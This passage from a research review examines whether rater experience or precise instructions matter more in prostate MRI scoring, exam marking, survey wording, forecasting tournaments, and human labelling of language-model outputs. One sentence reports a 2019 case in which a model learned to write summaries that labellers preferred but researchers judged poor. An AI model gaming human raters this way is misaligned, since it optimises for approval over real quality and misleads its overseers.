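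The researchers also used a formula, instead of the readers' own weighing, to compute a score from each reader's description of a lesion's shape, location and brightness. With this score the junior reached 0.78, slightly ahead of the seniors' 0.77 and 0.74. Rouvière and colleagues later built formulas from features such as the number of image types on which a lesion looked markedly abnormal. For cancers in the peripheral zone, the best formula reached 0.805 for one reader and 0.790 for the other, against 0.844 and 0.829 for their own Likert scores, and neither difference was statistically significant. A good enough rule for combining observations may therefore replace much of the expert weighing. But someone still has to decide what counts as a marked abnormality, and the formulas relied on trained radiologists for that.

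Rouvière and colleagues also varied the target, but only in their analysis. Their readers rated how likely each lesion was to be malignant. Doctors disagree about which prostate cancers matter, so the team scored the same ratings against three definitions based on the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how aggressive a cancer looks.

| Which cancers counted | Reader with 11 years | Reader with 1 year |
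|---|---|---|
| Gleason 7 or higher | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| The more aggressive form of Gleason 7 (4+3), or higher | 0.841 | 0.790 |
| Gleason 7 or higher that had grown beyond the prostate | 0.849 | 0.808 |

The more experienced reader's ratings were about equally accurate whichever definition the hospital might have meant, while the other reader's were less accurate on the two narrower ones. We would expect this if experts cope better with an underspecified question. But the readers' confidence intervals overlap, they had marked different sets of lesions, and both answered the same question. In a proper test, researchers would tell some readers which definition to use and leave others to guess.

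### Why gaps from separate studies don't add up

Larger studies have measured how much experience matters under one scale or the other. In *Interreader Variability of Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System Version 2*, Greer, Shih and colleagues (2019) had nine radiologists from six countries find and score lesions in 163 patients, with each reader seeing about 58. A score of 3 or more counted as a flag. Sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of patients without cancer whom the reader clears.

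| Prostate scans read in the past two years | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,000 | 93.9% | 84.0% |
| 500 to 2,000 | 91.9% | 46.3% |
| Fewer than 500 | 90.9% | 64.1% |

Skill clearly still made a large difference when the criteria were fixed. The most experienced readers found about as many cancers as the other six with far fewer false alarms, and their specificity was 84.0%, compared with 55.2% for the others. Greater reluctance to flag a scan does not fully explain this difference, because the other six would still have done worse on both measures if they had flagged only scores of 4 or more. Their specificity would have risen to about 71%, but their sensitivity would have fallen to about 87%.

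Two details make the result harder to interpret. The middle group had a lower specificity than the least experienced group, perhaps only because one or two of its three members were quick to report lesions. The researchers had also chosen the healthy patients partly because an earlier reading of their scans had found no lesion, so specificity here partly measures agreement with other radiologists. Readers who shared those radiologists' habits would have had an advantage.

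Di Franco, Souchon and colleagues (2023) had 21 radiologists score 240 lesions that the team had already picked out, with biopsies as the reference standard. Using version 2.1 of PI-RADS, seniors with at least five years' experience had an AUC of 0.80, while less experienced seniors and juniors both had 0.74. UroToday's commentary on the study, *Characterization of high grade prostate cancer at multiparametric MRI*, suggests that this is because applying the criteria takes experience, such as when a reader has to tell "focal" from "non-focal" enhancement. These criteria are maxims in Dreyfus's sense, since they help only someone who can already see the difference. The commentary suggests that stricter definitions probably would not help, because a revised classification of kidney cysts defined every term strictly and still failed to improve specificity or agreement.

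The gap is also large under Likert scoring. In *Accuracy of Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Kang, Jo and colleagues, 2021), two prostate specialists rescored scans more than 14 months after 33 general abdominal radiologists had originally read them. The specialists had a sensitivity of 85.9% and a specificity of 77.3%, compared with 70.7% and 46.8% for the original readers.

In the study by Kang and colleagues, which used Likert scoring and counted only scores of 4 or 5 as positive, specificity was 30.5 points higher for experienced readers than for less experienced ones. In the study by Greer and colleagues, which used PI-RADS, the gap was 28.8 points at a different cut-off and about 19 at the same one. The PI-RADS criteria therefore appear to reduce the advantage of experience by about 2 points or about 11, depending on the cut-off used. Neither estimate is obviously correct, because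 the cut-offs don't mean quite the same thing on the two scales.

The two studies also differed in their patients and readers. Greer and colleagues mixed men who had surgery for cancer with men who had normal scans, while Kang and colleagues studied men who had biopsies after the original readers' reports. Kang's sample may have included many of those readers' false alarms and few of the harmless shadows they had correctly ignored, which would exaggerate the specialists' advantage. "Experienced" readers had read more than 2,000 recent scans in one study and were specialists in the other. Any of these differences could produce an interaction of several points even if the scales had no effect, or hide a real effect of the scales.

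A researcher can avoid the problem by having the same readers score the same scans on both scales. Several teams have done this but recruited only experienced readers, so their results cover only experts. *Prostate Cancer Localization Using Multiparametric MR Imaging* used three readers with six years' experience each, *Likert vs PI-RADS v2* used expert uro-radiologists on 489 scans, and *Comparison of Likert and PI-RADS version 2 MRI scoring systems* (2020) used four experienced radiologists on 199 men. *Case-by-case combination of the prostate imaging reporting and data system version 2.1* included an expert and a resident, but they learned the patient's age, test results and symptoms at the same time as they were allowed to use the Likert score, so any improvement could have come from the extra information.

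Overall impression does not always do better, either. *Prostate imaging reporting and data system and Likert scoring system* gives an accuracy of 83.2% for PI-RADS and 73.3% for Likert. The Likert figure must be an error, because accuracy has to lie between sensitivity and specificity, which were 93.8% and 73.6%. The other figures imply an accuracy of about 77%. PI-RADS is still more accurate, but the Likert cut-off detected more of the cancers and produced more false alarms, so part of the difference reflects where the researchers set the cut-offs.

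### Marking English with and without teaching experience

Examination boards struggle to find enough teachers to mark their papers, so they have a practical reason to ask whether experience matters. In *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?* (Royal-Dawson and Baird, 2013), 57 markers marked the work of the same 98 pupils in a national English test for 14-year-olds. All had studied English at university, but only some had taught or marked before. They received the usual two days of training, and the study used a chief marker's marks as the reference standard.

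The test had a reading paper with 13 short-answer tasks, a long writing task worth 30 marks, and two tasks on Shakespeare. Here is each group's average correlation with the chief marker:

| | Number | Shakespeare reading | Shakespeare writing | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 17 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Trainee teachers | 16 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Teachers new to marking | 15 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
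| Experienced markers | 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The correlation rose steadily with experience on both Shakespeare tasks. The graduates did significantly worse than the experienced markers on both, and the trainee teachers did significantly worse on the Shakespeare reading task. The groups did not differ significantly on the short-answer reading tasks or the long writing task.

The openness of a task does not explain when experience helps. It can explain the short-answer result, because a mark scheme can list most of the acceptable answers and anyone who reads it carefully can apply it. But no scheme can list every good piece of writing, so experience should then have mattered on the long writing task. On that task, the graduates' marks differed from the chief marker's by 12.5% of the maximum on average, and the experienced markers' by 12.0%.

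Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that the Shakespeare tasks depended more on the curriculum. A teacher who has taught a play knows what 14-year-olds tend to write about it, while an English graduate may know the play better but not what to expect from pupils. In the model of misreading, the teachers would have had a higher p on these tasks. This supports the view that experts supply a missing standard, but only where they have learned the relevant one from experience.

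Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that machines or non-specialists could mark questions with exhaustive criteria, people with subject knowledge could mark those with vague criteria, and teachers could keep those that are both vague and closely tied to the curriculum. They made this proposal after seeing the results, and they admit that it may be hard to tell which questions depend on the curriculum until different markers have tried them. To test the proposal, an exam board would have to classify the questions on a new exam paper in advance and predict on which ones the graduates would do worse.

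Whether experience mattered depends on the measure. A correlation measures how closely a marker's ranking of the pupils matches the chief marker's, but not how strict the marker is. When Royal-Dawson and Baird looked at the size of the differences in marks, they found no significant difference between the groups on any part of the test. They also found no significant difference in how often markers gave pupils the same overall level as the chief marker, which graduates did 58.7% of the time and experienced markers 58.9%. Pupils received levels as well as marks, so having a graduate mark their work would, on average, have made little difference to the accuracy of their levels.

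Everyone in this study worked from the same mark schemes, so it can't show whether clearer schemes would have helped one group more. Shohamy, Gordon and Kramer came closer to testing this in a 1992 study. They had ten teachers and ten non-teachers score the writing from a test of English as a foreign language, and trained half of each group to use the rating scale. Royal-Dawson and Baird count it among several studies in which non-teachers marked about as reliably as teachers.

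### Graduates who mark mathematics and physics

In subjects with more definite answers, experience seems to matter even less. Suto and Nadas's *The 'Marking Expertise' projects* compared how accurately experts and graduates marked questions from GCSE papers, which pupils in England usually take at 16. The experts had taught and marked before, while the graduates had only a relevant degree. The groups' accuracy differed significantly on 1 of 20 mathematics questions and 2 of 13 physics questions, and all three differences were small. If the groups were equally good, 33 comparisons at the 5% level would still produce one or two significant results on average.

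We would expect this result if a detailed scheme leaves little for experience to add. But every graduate had studied physics, and someone who had given it up at school might have done much worse, so the result doesn't show that expertise is useless in the subject. Suto and Nadas also found that both kinds of markers were less accurate on harder questions and on those that required them to evaluate an answer instead of matching it to the scheme.

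Their experiment also varied the instructions to some extent. The markers did some marking, reviewed it with the Principal Examiner at a standardisation meeting, and then marked more. The meetings brought the two groups closer together and affected the graduates much more than the experts. Graduates became more accurate in both subjects, while experts improved only in physics. The graduates gained most on the questions that needed complex marking strategies, though they had the most room to improve there.

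If the meeting counts as a more detailed procedure, the interaction is negative, as we would expect if instructions mostly help people who lack a standard of their own. A little instruction may be enough to get this benefit. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, the newcomers who matched experienced raters had trained on only 20 essays, with immediate feedback on the correct score. But the Principal Examiner both led the meeting and set the marks that counted as correct, so some of the graduates' improvement may have come from learning that person's preferences.

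The markers' sense of how well they understood the mark scheme was not clearly related to their accuracy in either subject. In physics, greater confidence went with higher accuracy among experts but lower accuracy among graduates. Raters who have misread a question may therefore be the least likely to report that it is unclear, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on them to do so.

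### When more detailed mark schemes help

Suto and Nadas did not test different mark schemes on the same question. In *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, Bramley (2009) compared existing schemes for 1,012 questions from 38 examinations and measured how often an examiner and the team leader gave exactly the same mark. They agreed more often on questions with a single accepted answer than on questions where the scheme listed creditworthy points and left the examiner to recognise them. The difference was about 3 percentage points on one-mark questions and 10 on questions worth five to nine marks.

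Adding detail to mark schemes had mixed effects. On questions with a list of points, agreement between examiners was mostly 2 or 3 percentage points higher when the scheme had extra rules such as "also accept" or "only if", but on questions with a single accepted answer it was slightly lower. An examiner who can immediately see that an answer is right may gain nothing from a longer scheme and have more to keep in mind. Boards may also add rules to questions that have caused trouble, in which case the rules would be a result of disagreement and not its cause.

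For answers worth ten marks or more, examiners agreed with each other more often when the mark scheme described broad levels of quality than when it listed points. Bramley treats this finding with caution because the level-based questions came mostly from a few subjects. Still, it does not support the assumption that a looser scheme always produces less consistent marking.

Bramley also shows how a board can increase agreement between markers by changing the question. Suppose pupils have to name two types of rock, and the scheme accepts any two of igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The board could instead ask for two types other than igneous, so that only one pair of answers is correct. Markers would probably agree more, but the pupils would be answering a different question. A board that judged its schemes only by agreement would tend to drift towards questions like this one.

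### One overall score or several separate ones

Researchers studying essay marking have tested rater experience and type of scale together more directly. A holistic scale asks for one overall score, while an analytic scale asks for separate scores for features such as organisation and grammar. *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?* (Barkaoui, 2010) compared the holistic scores given and the criteria used by 31 experienced and 29 novice raters marking essays by people learning English as a second language. In a 2011 paper that looked at marking method as well as experience, Barkaoui reported that experienced raters agreed exactly on a score 26% of the time, and novices 20%. The experienced raters were also stricter and more consistent in their own scoring.

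The experienced raters evidently agreed more than the novices did about what standard to apply, but they still didn't agree very much. Like Davis's teachers, they seem to have brought their shared standard with them to the task. The two percentages compare raters, not scales, so they can't show whether the analytic scale narrowed the gap. Without a reference standard, we also can't tell whether the experienced raters' strictness was justified.

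A smaller study, *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (Barkaoui, 2007), provides tentative evidence about the expert row. Four teachers in Tunisia scored 24 essays with a holistic scale and then with a scale that separated several traits. They agreed less on the second scale, even though they had already seen the essays. Experienced readers using PI-RADS in the transition zone also agreed less when they had to follow separate criteria. However, differences between the four teachers affected the essay scores more than anything else did.

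Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, studied the marking of undergraduate essays over four years. Two assessors marked each essay independently, using either holistic descriptions of each grade (212 essays) or analytic ones (62 essays). Each assessor gave both a holistic and an analytic score. The two kinds of score did not differ significantly, regardless of which descriptions the assessors used or how experienced they were. But experienced assessors agreed more with the university's final grade than less experienced assessors did.

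Experience appeared to help and the form of the instructions appeared not to matter, which would mean no interaction and would count against both rival predictions. But an assessor who has just given an essay 65 overall is unlikely to give it analytic scores that add up to 50, so the two scores were bound to be similar. The final grade is also a doubtful standard, because if the university usually sides with the more experienced assessor in a disagreement, that assessor will agree more with the final grade even if the other is just as good a judge.

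Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, also explore methods without detailed schemes, in which markers compare pairs of essays, put several in order or assign only a broad level. These methods would suit the missing comparison, since a board could give both teachers and graduates the same essays with and without the scheme.

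### When an expert's mark is the right answer

In the prostate studies, tissue samples usually show who was right, although a biopsy can miss a cancer. Most of the marking studies instead use a senior examiner's marks as the standard. Suppose a chief marker unwittingly gives neat scripts two extra marks, and half the scripts are neat. A graduate who follows the scheme and ignores neatness will differ from the chief marker by one mark on average, and will look less accurate than an experienced marker who shares the chief marker's habit.

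This kind of bias favours experienced markers, so it can't easily explain why graduates did so well in mathematics and physics, but it could explain some of the teachers' lead on the Shakespeare tasks. Royal-Dawson and Baird's chief marker had the final say by definition, because the examination had no higher authority.

One way around the problem is to test whose marks best predict pupils' results in other examinations. The examination board OCR has suitable data because it gives some scripts to many junior examiners after a senior examiner has marked them. On 724 papers from 2015 to 2018, the average of the junior examiners' marks predicted pupils' other results slightly better than the senior examiner's mark did. Using the juniors' average instead of the senior's mark raised the average correlation from 0.744 to 0.771 in subjects such as history and English, but only from 0.788 to 0.793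 in science and mathematics.

An average of many marks is less noisy than a single mark, so a typical junior examiner could still be a worse judge than the senior one. The averages also gained most in the subjects where marking relies most on judgement, where boards might be most reluctant to do without a senior examiner. Results in other subjects are also an imperfect standard, because a junior examiner who rewards fluent writing in a history essay may predict the candidate's English grade better without being a better judge of history.

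## Question wording in surveys and forecasting

The experiments on scans and examination scripts mostly changed the rules for reaching a judgement. Survey researchers have changed how precisely the question is defined, by telling some people exactly what its words cover and leaving others to guess. Survey respondents are not experts in the usual sense, but they know more than anyone else about their own homes, jobs and purchases. If knowing the subject made up for vague wording, they should answer accurately even without the definitions.

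### Four steps to an answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering an attitude question into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgement from them, and turn that judgement into an answer. People answer factual questions in much the same way. A mother who hears "How many people live in your home?" has to decide what "live" means, recall who stays there, count them and give a number. If she counts a son who is away at college, she will give the wrong answer to a US government survey that excludes such students, even if she knows exactly where he is.

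A vague term misleads people at the first step, and the error affects later steps because they search their memories only for what they think the question is about. Vague answer options cause trouble at the last step, where two people who both eat out twice a week may choose different answers, one "often" and the other "sometimes". In the model of misreading, p depends on the first step and a depends on the other three.

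Even common words can have several meanings. Smith found that people understood "confidence" as trust, as capability, as attention to the common good, or as serving the respondent's own interests. A politics professor asked how much confidence she has in Congress must choose among these meanings, just as a first-time voter must.

In 1992 Floyd Fowler tested how much unclear terms affect survey results by rewriting seven questions based on national health surveys. Each question had at least one poorly defined term, and the new versions made the definitions clear. The estimates changed significantly. Many respondents had probably misread the original terms in the same way, since errors split evenly in both directions would have tended to cancel out. But a change in the overall estimate doesn't show which respondents had answered correctly.

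### When the interviewer may not explain

In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) checked whether individual answers were correct. They gave 109 people fictional floor plans, job descriptions and shopping receipts. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau, who could not see these documents, then telephoned them and asked 12 questions from government surveys. The agencies that ran the surveys had official definitions of the main terms, so each question had a correct answer.

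Half of the cases were straightforward. One question asked whether Pat had more than one job last week. In the straightforward version, Pat babysat for one family. In the complicated version, Pat babysat for several families, which officially still counts as one job because babysitters commonly do the same work for more than one employer.

All the interviewers read out the same questions, but they had different instructions about explaining them. People in all five groups were nearly always right about the straightforward cases. Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, give these figures for the complicated ones, to which the last column adds the typical length of an interview:

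| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers in complicated cases | Median interview |
|---|---|---|
| Never explain a term | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition if asked | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| Explain in their own words if asked | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition whenever it seemed necessary | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
| Explain in their own words whenever it seemed necessary | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

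The respondents had an average of 15.8 years of education, close to a four-year university degree, and had all the facts in front of them, but they didn't know a convention that they had no way of working out. Extra attention from the interviewer was not enough to help. In 46 complicated cases where interviewers gave accurate but irrelevant parts of a definition, respondents answered only 33% correctly, hardly better than with no explanation.

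Skill can even reduce accuracy in such cases. Suppose a receipt shows that Kelly bought a floor lamp, and the question is whether Kelly bought household furniture. The correct answer is no, because the official definition excludes lamps. A careful reader who thinks of a lamp as furniture will wrongly say yes, while a reader who overlooks the lamp will correctly say no. The model of misreading predicts this when the usual reading and the intended one lead to opposite answers. Schober and colleagues built their complicated cases around such conflicts, so 28% is not an estimate of ordinary surveys' accuracy.

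People often failed to notice that they needed help. When they could ask for an explanation, they did so in 47% of the complicated cases. Conrad and Schober describe a later experiment in which people answered the same questions on a computer and could click for a definition. They clicked in 83% of complicated cases when told to use the definitions to make sure they understood correctly, but in only 23% when told just that definitions were available. Respondents have little reason to suspect that "bedroom" or "job" has a special meaning in a survey, and they lose nothing if they misunderstand it.

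The interviewers' own experience did not help either. In a second experiment, 11 interviewers from the same facility worked as they normally did, and their respondents got 36% of complicated cases right. Interviewers with more months in the job tended to get less accurate answers in these cases (a correlation of −0.63). They also tended to keep more strictly to the script, but not to a statistically significant degree. Eleven people are too few to support a general conclusion, but years of reading questions exactly as written could plausibly make interviewers less ready to explain them, even where their employer lets them do so on request.

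### Real homes and real purchases

In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), 227 people across the United States answered questions about their own lives in two interviews about a week apart. No one got explanations in the first interview. In the second, interviewers could explain terms to 109 of them.

Respondents who got explanations changed 22% of their answers, compared with 11% in the group that never got them. The share of their reported purchases that fitted the official definitions rose from 58% to 95%, while the other group's stayed at about 57%. One respondent first said five people lived in the home, including a sister at college, and corrected this to four after hearing the definition.

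Explanations had about the same effect on how often people changed their answers at every level of education. This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether education and precise wording interact, and it gives no sign that educated people can work out an unstated definition. But a changed answer is only indirect evidence of a more accurate answer, and 17 of the 227 respondents had not finished high school, which is a small group for comparison. The interviewers who could explain terms had also warned people that official definitions might differ from their own, so the warning may have caused some of the changes.

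A survey agency could put the definitions into the questions, which would work well for some of them. When people misunderstood a question about buying "whiskey or other liquors", they had usually counted beer or wine, and a short phrase could exclude both. Problems with "household furniture" involved 23 of the 26 parts of its definition. Some of these problems may have been lapses of memory, because the count includes items that people mentioned in only one of their interviews, but no short phrase would cover them all. Reading the whole definition to everyone would lengthen the interview even for people who had bought an ordinary table.

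If interviewers decide when to explain a question, the answers might depend on who asks it. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) tested this in a national face-to-face survey in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* Explanations improved the answers without substantially or frequently increasing the differences between interviewers.

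### Whether education protects people from poor wording

Other researchers have asked whether more able people are less affected by how a question is asked, usually using education as a proxy for ability. Narayan and Krosnick (1996) found that the order of the answer options most affected people with the least education, and that its effect did not differ significantly between people with medium and high levels of education.

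Researchers measure a response order effect by reversing the options for half of the respondents. Suppose 54% choose "crime" as the country's more important problem when they hear it after "unemployment", and 50% choose it when they hear it first. The order effect is 4 percentage points. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 such experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys. On average, an option gained 2.2 points by coming last. The effect was larger when the question was harder to understand, especially among people who had not finished high school.

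A larger wording effect among less educated people supports the view that skilled raters can cope with poor wording. For example, if poor wording lowers accuracy by 15 points among less educated people and by 5 points among more educated people, clearer wording will narrow the gap between them by 10 points. If the weak form of the claim that expertise depends on precise wording were true, clearer wording would widen the gap.

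But Holbrook and colleagues measured how easily people's answers shifted, not whether they were correct. A group that always misread the question in the same way could show no order effect. They also measured difficulty by the number of sentences and the length of sentences and words, which is very different from vagueness. The official definition of living in a home takes several sentences, so adding it would make the question more precise but also harder by this measure.

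Respondents' lack of effort could also explain much of the result. Someone who wants to finish the call may accept the first answer that seems good enough. When an interviewer reads out the options, the last one is freshest in the person's mind. A radiologist who is trying to judge a scan correctly may misunderstand a vague question for different reasons.

Later studies do not consistently find that education helps. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated two famous experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries. In one of the original experiments, from 1947, 14% of Americans would let businesses donate to political campaigns if asked about businesses first, but 24% would if they had just answered the same question about labour unions. The union question had presumably made some of them think about treating both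 sides equally. Narayan and Krosnick had found that such effects were stronger among less educated people, perhaps because educated people think of fairness without a prompt. Stark and colleagues found that education made no difference to the effects in either experiment.

*Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* reports mixed results. Less educated people said "don't know" more often in several surveys, while highly educated people more often chose options near the top of the list. No level of education was linked to the same undesirable behaviour in all or nearly all of the surveys. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz describes data in which people with postgraduate degrees were the most inclined to agree with statements regardless of their content. Cruz calls this surprising given decades of contrary findings, but people who agree with everything may also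 be inattentive when reporting their education.

The two lines of research may not conflict, because they concern different faults in question wording. Ability can help people follow a confusing sentence, but it doesn't tell them about a convention the sentence leaves out. A lawyer may work out a double negative faster than most people, but legal training doesn't teach that a babysitter with five clients counts as having one job, which a labour statistician would probably know. Experts may therefore be able to supply a missing standard when a question comes from their own field and follows its conventions, but may do no better than other educated people when it doesn't.

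### Checking how people use a scale

Even people who understand a question in the same way may use its answer scale differently. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues described a method for detecting this, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone answers the main question and also rates the same short descriptions of fictional people or cases, so differences in these ratings can reveal differences in how people use the scale.

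Suppose three doctors rate a chatbot's reply and two reference replies for safety from 1 to 5. The weaker reference omits an important warning, and the stronger one includes it only in the last line.

| | Weaker reference | Stronger reference | Chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Doctor B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Doctor C | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The researcher first checks that all three doctors put the references in the same order, then replaces each doctor's score for the chatbot's reply with the reply's position relative to that doctor's references: 1 for below the weaker one, 2 for level with it, 3 for between the two, 4 for level with the stronger one and 5 for above both. The reply gets a 3 from Doctors A and B and a 4 from Doctor C.

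On the original scores, Doctors B and C seemed to agree and Doctor A seemed stricter. After the correction, Doctors A and B agree, because Doctor B scores everything one point higher than Doctor A. Doctor C uses the scale as Doctor A does but has a higher opinion of the reply. The method shows only how the doctors differ, so Doctor C may still be right.

King and colleagues designed the method for people describing their own lives. In their best-known example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. The order reversed when the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of fictional citizens, who were the same in both countries.

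The method assumes that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way and that each person applies the same standard to the vignettes as to the main question. A vague target can break the first assumption. If one doctor takes "good" to mean safe and another takes it to mean well explained, they may rank a safe but confusing reply and a clear but dangerous one in opposite orders. The researcher can't correct this by shifting anyone's scores, but the reversal is a warning that the doctors are judging different things.

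Vignettes of this kind could have clarified the dispute among the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. One reference reply could have included a disclaimer but no advice to seek help, and another could have included the advice but no disclaimer. If Raters A and C had ranked the two replies in opposite orders, a difference in strictness alone could not have explained their disagreement.

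Roush and Sood (2026) give a reason to doubt the second assumption, at least in politics. They showed Americans small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether each had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either a Democratic president or a Republican Congress. People judged identical figures less favourably, by 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, when the question mentioned the party they opposed. They may have seen the figures differently or chosen the answer that suited their side. In either case, vignettes about neutral people would not show how these respondents rate their opponents.

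### Forecasting questions that someone can settle

*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two common excuses for wrong forecasts: the predicted event almost happened, or it will still happen eventually. Suppose an analyst predicts "serious conflict" between two countries, and a year later their navies exchange warning shots. The analyst can claim the prediction was correct, even if a critic disagrees.

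Forecasting tournament organisers avoid arguments over whether a forecast came true by deciding in advance what will count as a yes. "Will the two navies exchange fire, with at least one death, before 1 June?" specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline. The organisers also need to choose the source they will use to decide whether it happened. Without these details, they could not score the forecasts or tell which forecasters were skilled.

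An exact question can still miss what its author cares about. If the question asks whether a conflict will cause deaths, a sea blockade that killed nobody would count as a no, although it might matter more than a brief exchange of fire. A forecaster who understood the blockade's importance could give an excellent warning about it and receive no credit.

The best evidence on precision in forecasting comes from tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. IARPA required every question to be precise enough for judges to record the outcome. The tournaments show that some people are much better than others at answering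 precise questions, but they included no vague questions for comparison.

### What happens when forecasts are rounded

Friedman and colleagues instead made the answers less precise. Forecasters gave percentages, which the researchers later rounded to imitate the words intelligence analysts use. An analyst who writes "we assess that the government will fall" implies little more than that the event is likely. To imitate such statements, the researchers rounded every forecast below 50% to 25% and every forecast above 50% to 75%. They also tried rounding to three categories, like low, moderate and high confidence, and to seven, like a scale from "remote" to "almost certain".

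They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

The formula helps to explain who has most to lose from rounding. If an event has a probability q and the forecaster states s, the expected score is:

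q(1 − q) + (s − q)²

The second part is zero for a forecaster who states the true probability. Rounding an accurate 80% to 75% adds only 0.0025 to an expected score of 0.16. Rounding an accurate 95% to 75% adds 0.04 to an expected score of 0.0475, which nearly doubles it. Rounding therefore worsens scores most for people who can tell when they have good reason to be nearly certain. It can help an overconfident forecaster, because it pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle.

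The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the competition, which called its top 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters. These people knew a fair amount about foreign policy but were not necessarily experts on the subjects of the questions. Here are the medians across questions for them and two other groups:

| | Brier score before rounding | Increase with seven categories | With three | With two |
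|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Better forecasters lost more accuracy on every scale. With two categories, error scores rose by an average of 15% for the untrained people and 562% for the superforecasters. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the superforecasters began with such low scores that even a small increase was proportionally large. The 562% must be due in large part to questions on which they had been almost perfect.

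Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of the absolute losses. With two categories, the untrained people's score would worsen from 0.162 to about 0.178, and the superforecasters' from 0.032 to about 0.077. The superforecasters' advantage would fall from 0.130 to about 0.101, or by a little over a fifth. So a coarse scale hides part of their skill, but they remain far ahead. If we treat a precise answer scale as analogous to a precise question, this result fits the weak form of the claim about expertise and contradicts the strong form.

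Friedman and colleagues found that forecasting accuracy, an hour of training in probability, and working in a team predicted who could make use of a finer scale. Education and scores on a mathematics test did not predict this once the researchers accounted for accuracy. This is another reason not to use credentials as a measure of skill, because someone who hired forecasters for their doctorates might gain little from giving them a 100-point scale.

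These results are not direct evidence about vague questions, because everyone knew what would count as a yes and rounding affected only the last of the four steps, reporting the answer. To test the first step, a tournament could ask some forecasters whether "serious conflict" will break out and others whether the two navies will exchange fire with at least one death, then score both groups by the second question. Superforecasters might lose most of their lead on the vague version, or keep it by guessing what the organisers had in mind.

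Rounding may also understate the harm done by vague words, because it leaves out the errors readers make when they misjudge which range of probabilities a word stands for. Friedman and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

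## How raters of language-model outputs have been chosen and instructed

Developers who train language models on human judgements have also had trouble with vague words such as "better", "helpful" and "harmful". For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI hired labellers to pick the best of four texts and gave them instructions and about 100 example comparisons. On summaries, the labellers made the same choice as the researchers 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The language model learned to write summaries that the labellers liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor. In the model of misreading, many labellers probably had a low p, because they were judging a different kind of quality from the one the researchers had in mind.

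Four later projects tried different remedies. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made InstructGPT, which handled a much wider range of requests. Anthropic described a chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and DeepMind described another, Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

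| Project | How the team chose raters | What raters had to decide | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | Trained and monitored freelancers, and fired the weakest | Which of two summaries is better, given six qualities in rough order of importance | 77% with the researchers |
| InstructGPT | Screening test | How to rank several answers, given definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" | 73% with one another |
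| Anthropic's assistant | Quality of their own writing | Which of two answers is more helpful and honest, or more harmful, mostly in their own sense of the words | About 63% with the researchers |
| Sparrow | UK graduates who passed comprehension checks | Which answer is best and, in a separate task, whether the chatbot broke one named rule | 67% with one another on the best of three |

### Choosing the raters

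None of these teams chose raters for knowing a subject such as medicine or law. For InstructGPT, applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the team looked for about 75% agreement with its own labels. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate requests and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Someone could do well on the agreement tests by being good at spotting harm or by sharing the researchers' idea of harm, so the screening probably selected for both.

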